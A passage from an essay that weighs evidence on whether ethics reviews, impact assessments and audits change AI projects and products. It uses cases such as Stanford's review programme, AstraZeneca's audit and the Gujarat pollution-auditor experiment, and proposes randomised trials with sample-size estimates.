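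We can't tell from these figures whether Stanford's review or ICLR's flags change more research. Stanford's 58% is the share of researchers who felt influenced, while ICLR's 17% is the share of papers with a visible change. The share of Stanford interviewees who named a specific change is more comparable to the ICLR figure, but that was only four people, or 25% of the group, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 52%.

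By November 2024, the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Panels and researchers had identified a risk of bias in 80% of the institute's projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures don't measure how often people changed a project because of the risks they identified.

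One team in the institute's examples did go further than the review required. It was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged the team to do more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for help. The panel then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

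### The weakness of self-reported influence

People who sincerely say that a review influenced their work may still be wrong, because they can't observe what they would have done without it. "Influence" can also mean anything from a moment's reflection to a new research question.

The Stanford respondents also had reasons to be positive. They had just received money from the programme and might apply again. A few had chosen the programme partly because of the review, so they may have cared more about ethics than most researchers. A dean with authority over some of the researchers helped run the study, though Bernstein and colleagues kept the dean away from the data and had outsiders conduct the interviews. They also acknowledge that they had no record of the researchers' attitudes or habits before the review.

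Researchers may also understate a review's influence in their answers, either because they forget that an idea came from a panel or because they don't want to credit a hostile reviewer. The ICLR interviewees who dismissed their reviews may have learned more from them than they admitted.

In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) tested an impact assessment they had designed for researchers at technology companies. Fifteen research interns at a large American company tried it on their own projects for a week. All 15 said they would recommend it to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again themselves, and many of the rest found it too long. One intern, who found it useful for new research ideas, said they would fill it in if the team were going to discuss it at a meeting, but might not do so voluntarily.

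The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on the form, and 12 said it had strengthened their belief that they should consider the harm their research might do. One intern, who was developing technology for blind people, had assumed it could do no harm but planned to change the design after finding some unintended consequences. This was the clearest sign that the form might affect a system, but the study ended before anyone could check whether the intern made the change.

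The researchers also chose not to analyse what the interns had written, because that would have revealed unpublished work, so the study did not measure the quality of the assessments or their effect. Interns may not be typical of company researchers. Full-time staff were reluctant to participate because it would take time and competitors might learn about their projects. In separate interviews with 25 researchers, most of them at technology companies, many said that their work affected society only through products, yet they had little influence over how product teams used it. They tended to leave responsibility for those effects to the product teams.

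A better way to measure influence would be to compare a project's pre-review plan with what the researchers eventually did. Stanford already has the original proposals and statements, and planned to revisit each project in the researchers' annual grant reports. People who didn't know what the panel had said could judge how important any changes to the plans were.

### What 161 studies found in companies

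The largest overview of ethics work in companies is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026). They reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in companies try to make AI fair, transparent, private and safe. All of the reviewers had written such studies themselves.

Studies of developers found that ethics work had become much more organised. In early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness as part of their job. Those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after bad publicity, and some discovered problems by accident. From about 2023, more companies had specialist staff, regular testing procedures and internal audits. Researchers in earlier studies often had to introduce participants to software for measuring bias, but many participants in later studies already used it.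 Some companies even judged employees partly on the quality of their documentation.

Part of this trend may come from changes in who was interviewed. Once companies had created jobs in AI ethics, researchers could interview the people in those jobs, who knew more about the subject. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They also thought their industry had come to treat ethics as more important.

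People who use a tool don't always use it well. In one study, many participants ran every fairness test in a software package without understanding the differences, then picked results to argue that their model was fair. In another, some participants tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This often fails because other information, such as job history, can reveal it.

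More than 100 of the 161 studies found that guidelines and tools were too general for the work people were doing. A bank, for example, must follow fair-lending laws and may not be allowed to collect the data that a standard fairness test needs. Most tools also examine a model's outputs, which exist only after the team has chosen the problem and the data. Some researchers have responded by designing tools with the people who will use them. Only 19 of the studies proposed a tool for a particular field, application or stage of development.

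The most common complaint was a lack of support from the organisation. More than 120 studies reported that companies gave ethics work a lower priority than developing and releasing AI. Ethics teams were short of staff, and product schedules often left them time for only superficial tests. Employees who wanted to delay a launch met resistance from managers. The problem was worse in start-ups, where people often worried about the company's survival. Some employees feared that their reviews had become a "check-the-box" exercise, and others left ethics work for better-funded projects.

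These findings are good evidence about what employees experience, because so many studies agree. They are much weaker evidence about products, because 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. An engineer can reliably say that the company now tests for bias, but not that its software is fairer as a result. Most of the studies also concerned older kinds of AI, such as software that scores loan applications, so the findings may not apply to the companies developing the most capable models today.

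Deng and colleagues warn that new roles and procedures can lead to "symbolic compliance", where a company satisfies a rule on paper without changing what it does. They cite research on American personnel departments, which responded to anti-discrimination law by creating procedures that courts accepted as signs of good faith, even at firms where little else had changed. Many studies of AI companies could not have detected this problem, because they recorded procedures but not their results.

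### The audit of AstraZeneca

Few researchers have been able to observe a company going through an ethics audit. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing AstraZeneca. The company has more than 76,000 employees and uses AI to search for new medicines, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020, its board published principles for the ethical use of data and AI. AstraZeneca then chose an outside auditor and commissioned it to carry out an audit in 2021.

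The audit was one of four company-wide measures at AstraZeneca. The second was a document that turned the principles into more specific commitments, the third was an online guide for staff, and the fourth was the creation of a board to review high-risk uses and an internal advice service. These measures did change procedures, but AstraZeneca introduced them as part of the same programme as the audit, so they aren't evidence of what the audit achieved.

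Some of the commitments were hard to audit. AstraZeneca promised, for example, to "endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor could check which patients a dataset left out, but would struggle to judge whether the company had made the effort it promised. Each part of the company could also set up its own system for overseeing AI, provided that it followed the shared principles. This let a laboratory and a sales department work differently, but it meant that an auditor couldn't assume findings about one applied to the other.

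Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were familiar from other kinds of corporate management. The company had to agree on common standards, decide what the audit should cover, explain it to staff and get them to change how they worked. It also had trouble measuring the outcomes of its ethics programme, despite its long experience of clinical trials, so other companies probably will too.

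*Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), which covers two years at AstraZeneca, reports that the outside review gave the company valuable feedback on how to improve its oversight of AI. Several of its authors were AstraZeneca employees who had helped set up that oversight, and the company had funded Mökander's research. They had excellent access but also an interest in the programme's success. In his thesis from this work, Mökander concludes that well-designed ethics audits help organisations find and reduce some risks but have significant limitations. The case is better evidence that a large company can carry out such an audit than that the audit made AstraZeneca's AI systems more ethical. The trial of PRAISE on Dora also produced suggestions but no reported changes.

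### Experiments on ethical decisions

Unlike interviews, an experiment can show what people would have done without an intervention. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants, but not a control group, to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. This instruction had no observable effect on participants' decisions.

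This is good evidence that reminding people of a code does little, at least when they are making hypothetical choices in a single sitting. It is weaker evidence about ethics reviews, because nobody questioned the participants' decisions, as a Stanford panel would have, or withheld money. The experiment also couldn't rule out a small effect.

*Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2019), a small study by Vakkuri and Kemell, was more encouraging. It followed five student software projects that used RESOLVEDD, a step-by-step method from business ethics for making difficult decisions. The students behaved more responsibly, even though they were required to use the method. But there was no control group, and the students may have acted differently because they knew their ethics were being studied. The results are compatible with those of the 2018 experiment, since a method that people have to apply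 throughout a project could affect them more than a reminder to consider a code.

Researchers have run few experiments since the 2018 one. Deng and colleagues' review, whose earliest papers date from 2019, includes two. The classroom comparison of impact assessment forms measured only opinions.

A grant programme like Stanford's would be a good place for a better experiment. Every applicant could write a statement, and the panel could read them all and deal with any serious dangers immediately. The programme could then randomly assign half of the remaining projects to receive the panel's comments at the start and the other half to receive them six months later. Just before the second group got its comments, people who didn't know which group each project was in could compare each project with its original plan.

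If the comments raised the share of projects with a substantive change from 10% to 30%, the programme would need about 124 projects, 62 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stanford had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024.

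## What makes a review lead to change?

In the AI cases with the clearest changes, someone outside the company had a hold over it. The European Commission could suspend TikTok's rewards programme, and Raji and Buolamwini could publish a company's error rates next to its name. Most other reviews ended in advice that the organisation was free to ignore. These cases suggest four conditions that might make a review more likely to change a product:

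- The review comes while choices are still open.
- The reviewer can withhold something the organisation wants, such as money, permission or a good reputation.
- The organisation cannot choose the auditor or the scope of the review.
- Someone checks afterwards that the organisation kept its promises.

All four sound like common sense, but hardly anyone has tested them on AI. The best evidence comes from pollution control, planning and privacy.

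### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's exhaust, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards looked strong on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

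Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions, most of them textile plants, and randomly put 233 under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

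- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
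- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year only, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Checking one visit in five makes habitual cheating risky. If the checkers choose visits independently, an auditor who invents the results of one visit has an 80% chance of avoiding a check, but that chance falls to 11% for an auditor who invents the results of ten.

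Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of those factories as within the legal limit for particles in boiler exhaust, with most readings just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did not work just by attracting better auditors.

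About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' pollution. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, a unit based on how much readings vary between factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings under the old system raise the estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

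The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. When a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator rarely threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. An honest report therefore carried little risk for a factory slightly over the limit.

The reform made audit reports more accurate and the water cleaner, but it did not increase the share of factories that submitted an audit, which was about 70% in both groups. A researcher who only counted reports would have found no effect.

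### The parts the experiment could not separate

Each factory in the reform group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the changes separately and doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, a better-paid auditor could simply keep the extra money. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

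There is limited evidence about two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the reform rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, though something else may have changed at the same time. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a back-checker had visited one of their client factories. Both comparisons are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise either change.

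The regulator also had the same power to punish factories in both groups of the experiment, and the reform gave it better information about which ones to punish. The results are therefore not evidence that honest audits reduce harm when nobody can impose a penalty.

A law that only had governments choose AI auditors, as some have proposed, would copy one part of the Gujarat reform, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same benefit from that part alone. The case also weakens the argument for relying on accreditation and rotation, since Gujarat already had both when its auditors were inventing results.

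### Environmental assessments mostly lead to small changes

An environmental impact assessment comes before construction, and a public authority can usually refuse the project. It therefore meets the first two conditions, at least formally. In *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) reviewed studies of what these assessments achieve. In Britain, about half to two-thirds of projects changed in some way, but most of the changes were "fine tuning". In Kobus and Lee's sample, 47% of projects had minor changes and 11% had major ones.

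Assessments rarely stopped a project. Wood and Jones studied 40 British planning decisions, and planning officers thought only one would have gone the other way without an assessment. They thought the assessment had made no difference to about half of the decisions. In the rest, it had other benefits, such as suggesting conditions to attach to the permission. In a survey of 14 jurisdictions, six had rejected no projects after an assessment, and the other eight had rejected at most 20%.

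These figures could be too high or too low. Most come from questionnaires, interviews and project documents, without a comparison group of similar projects that had no assessment. Companies often revise their plans anyway, so the figures may include changes that the assessment did not cause. Planning officers who said that an assessment had influenced them did not always mention it in their own reports on the project. The figures may also miss damaging projects that companies never propose because they expect them to fail. Cashmore and colleagues found some evidence of this deterrent effect, but it is very hard to measure.

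More recent work has found much the same. In *Influence of EIA on project planning and design*, Gronow (2022) describes a "modest and highly variable influence" that rarely leads to profound change.

The studies support early review, but an early assessment may no longer describe the project if nobody updates it. In Wood and Jones's sample, 31% of projects changed only before the company published its assessment, and 16% changed only afterwards. Frost found that half of the projects he studied changed after publication, which can make the promised safeguards obsolete.

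### Privacy assessments and the problem of follow-up

Since 2002, American federal agencies have had to assess how systems that hold personal information would affect privacy before buying or building them. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan compared two agencies' assessments of the same technology, a chip that can be identified from a distance by radio. The State Department, which wanted to put the chips in passports, wrote a page and a half that did not discuss the risks or the alternatives. The Department of Homeland Security, which wanted to put them in forms carried by foreign visitors, wrote 48 pages on the design, the threats to privacy and the safeguards.

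Both agencies had the same legal duty, so the duty alone can't explain the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan point to the agencies' staff, expertise, culture and internal structure. But even with better privacy staff, Homeland Security had, by its own figures, no compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one.

The outcomes are harder to interpret. Homeland Security's official reason for abandoning its chips in 2007 was that they could not show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy assessment encouraged the scrutiny that exposed this failure, which is plausible. The State Department went ahead with its passports but changed them significantly after public criticism. Critics can evidently force a change even when the official assessment is poor.

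European law has required assessments of high-risk data processing since 2018, but there is still little good evidence of their effects. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries. A few had real power. One said they would block an activity if the risks were too high, and another said they would stop the project.

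Follow-up was much less consistent. Of the eleven participants who discussed verifying that an organisation had introduced the safeguards it promised, six followed up. Four had little or no view of what happened, or were not involved at that stage. The other had used their institution's bargaining power to obtain audit rights, so that independent auditors could check, for example, whether a supplier deleted data on time. Six participants said that organisations did not review their assessments after completing them. One consultant's clients tended to think they were finished and forget about the document.

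The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and those contacts' referrals, so the numbers don't show how common each practice is. The interviews also can't show whether the assessments made anyone's data safer, but they do show how a promise can go unchecked even when the law requires the assessment and a specialist carries it out.

### How the conditions fit the AI cases

Reviewing early seems to matter less for software than for a power station. TikTok and the companies named in *Gender Shades* all changed products that people were already using. Some choices are harder to reverse, such as collecting data, as one Stanford researcher had already done, or building Dora to call many patients at once. A late review can still lead a company to retrain a model, but it is less likely to change what the company sells.

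There is better evidence that a review leads to change when the reviewer has the power to withhold something. TikTok acted within days of a threat to suspend its programme. *Gender Shades* had no legal force, but bad publicity was probably enough because the fault was easy to understand and the companies could fix it. The power to withhold has little effect if reviewers rarely use it on ethical grounds, as with the conference reviewers whose ethics flags seldom decided whether a paper was accepted. It can also backfire when nobody checks for evasion, because a New York employer with a bad audit result may be safer publishing nothing.

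Evidence is mixed on whether it matters who chooses the auditor. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case despite its gaps, while the auditors Facebook chose for its civil rights audit severely criticised the company. In AI, who sets the standard for the audit may matter more. Gujarat's rules fixed the pollutants and the limits, so the researchers only had to take away the factory's choice of auditor. Under the Illinois law, a developer writes the safety framework that its auditor will apply. A randomly assigned auditor would probably be more willing to report that a developer had violated its framework, but could not strengthen a weak framework.

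The fourth condition, follow-up, has the least direct evidence. Gujarat's back-checkers tested whether auditors reported truthfully, not whether factories kept their promises. Raji and Buolamwini's second test measured how much the companies' face analysis had improved, but the companies may not have expected a second test when they made their changes. To find out whether follow-up itself causes change, researchers would have to compare organisations that expect a later check with similar ones that don't.

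### Pollution has an agreed measure

An engineering college could return to a factory ten days after the auditor, use the same equipment on the same pipe, and get a comparable reading. Readings vary from day to day, but an auditor whose results are always lower than the college's is probably careless or dishonest. The regulator can therefore pay auditors for accuracy without having to decide what counts as pollution.

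Nobody can do this for the claim that a system is ethically acceptable. Two honest assessors can disagree about whether taxi drivers could reasonably reject a robo-taxi service without either having done bad work. Paying the first assessor to match the second would reward guessing what the second will think. Over time, assessors might converge on the safest conventional answer and stop raising unusual objections.

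A second auditor could recheck some of the claims that support an ethical verdict, for example by recalculating an impact ratio from the original applicant records or using a computer log to count how many files care officers opened. These checks would catch invented or careless evidence, but they would not show that the first auditor had chosen the right groups to compare, or that the council should ration care by score.

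AI also lacks some other features that made the Gujarat reform possible. Hundreds of factories needed similar audits, whereas only a few companies develop frontier models, and an auditor may need months to understand one of them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have a lot to learn about each client. In both fields, the audited party can behave differently during a test. Factories knew their audit dates in advance and could run their cleaning equipment on the day.

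### A trial with product teams

A large company or a government could test reviews on its own AI projects. Before design begins, each team would file a plan describing its data, model, users, safeguards and launch date. Researchers would then randomly assign each team to write an ethics assurance case, complete an algorithmic impact assessment or follow the usual practice. All teams would still do whatever the law requires, and anyone who found a serious danger would report it immediately.

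A year later, assessors who did not know which group a team was in would compare the product with its plan and look for substantive changes that affect people's rights or safety, such as a different threshold for refusing an application or a stronger role for staff. They would record small design changes, major redesigns and cancelled projects separately, since one cancellation could matter more than a dozen small changes. Cancelled projects would stay in the results, because leaving them out would make a review that stopped the worst projects seem to have had no effect on them.

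More changes wouldn't necessarily mean better products, so the researchers would also run the same tests on each finished product, for instance comparing error rates between groups on data the team had never seen. People affected by the products could judge the changes without knowing what had prompted them. Their judgements wouldn't settle whether a product was ethically acceptable, but they could reveal changes that looked like improvements and helped nobody.

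Suppose 20% of teams make a substantive change under usual practice, and a review raises the share to 40%. A trial comparing both types of review with usual practice would need about 82 teams in each of its three groups, or 246 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one type of review and usual practice. If 40% of teams made changes after assurance cases and 30% did after impact assessments, the same chance of detecting that difference would require about 356 teams in each of those two groups. A first trial should therefore test whether either review leads to more change than usual practice, rather than which review is better.

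The same trial could test follow-up without adding any teams. The researchers would tell a random half of the 164 teams doing a review that someone would return after six months to check whether they had kept their promises. With 82 teams in each half, the trial could detect a difference of about the same size. It would also isolate the effect of follow-up, which the Gujarat experiment could not do.

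Finding enough teams would be difficult. Canada's register listed about 180 systems in development across the federal government, and many would be unsuitable. Teams also share staff, so an engineer who learns to look for unfair outcomes on one project may do the same on a project in the usual-practice group. Assigning whole departments instead of teams would reduce this problem but require a larger trial.

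The organisation would also have to accept results that might embarrass it. In Gujarat, the regulator took part from the start and approved the changes the researchers tested, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. A company could make a similar commitment by agreeing, before the first team is assigned, that the researchers will publish whatever they find.
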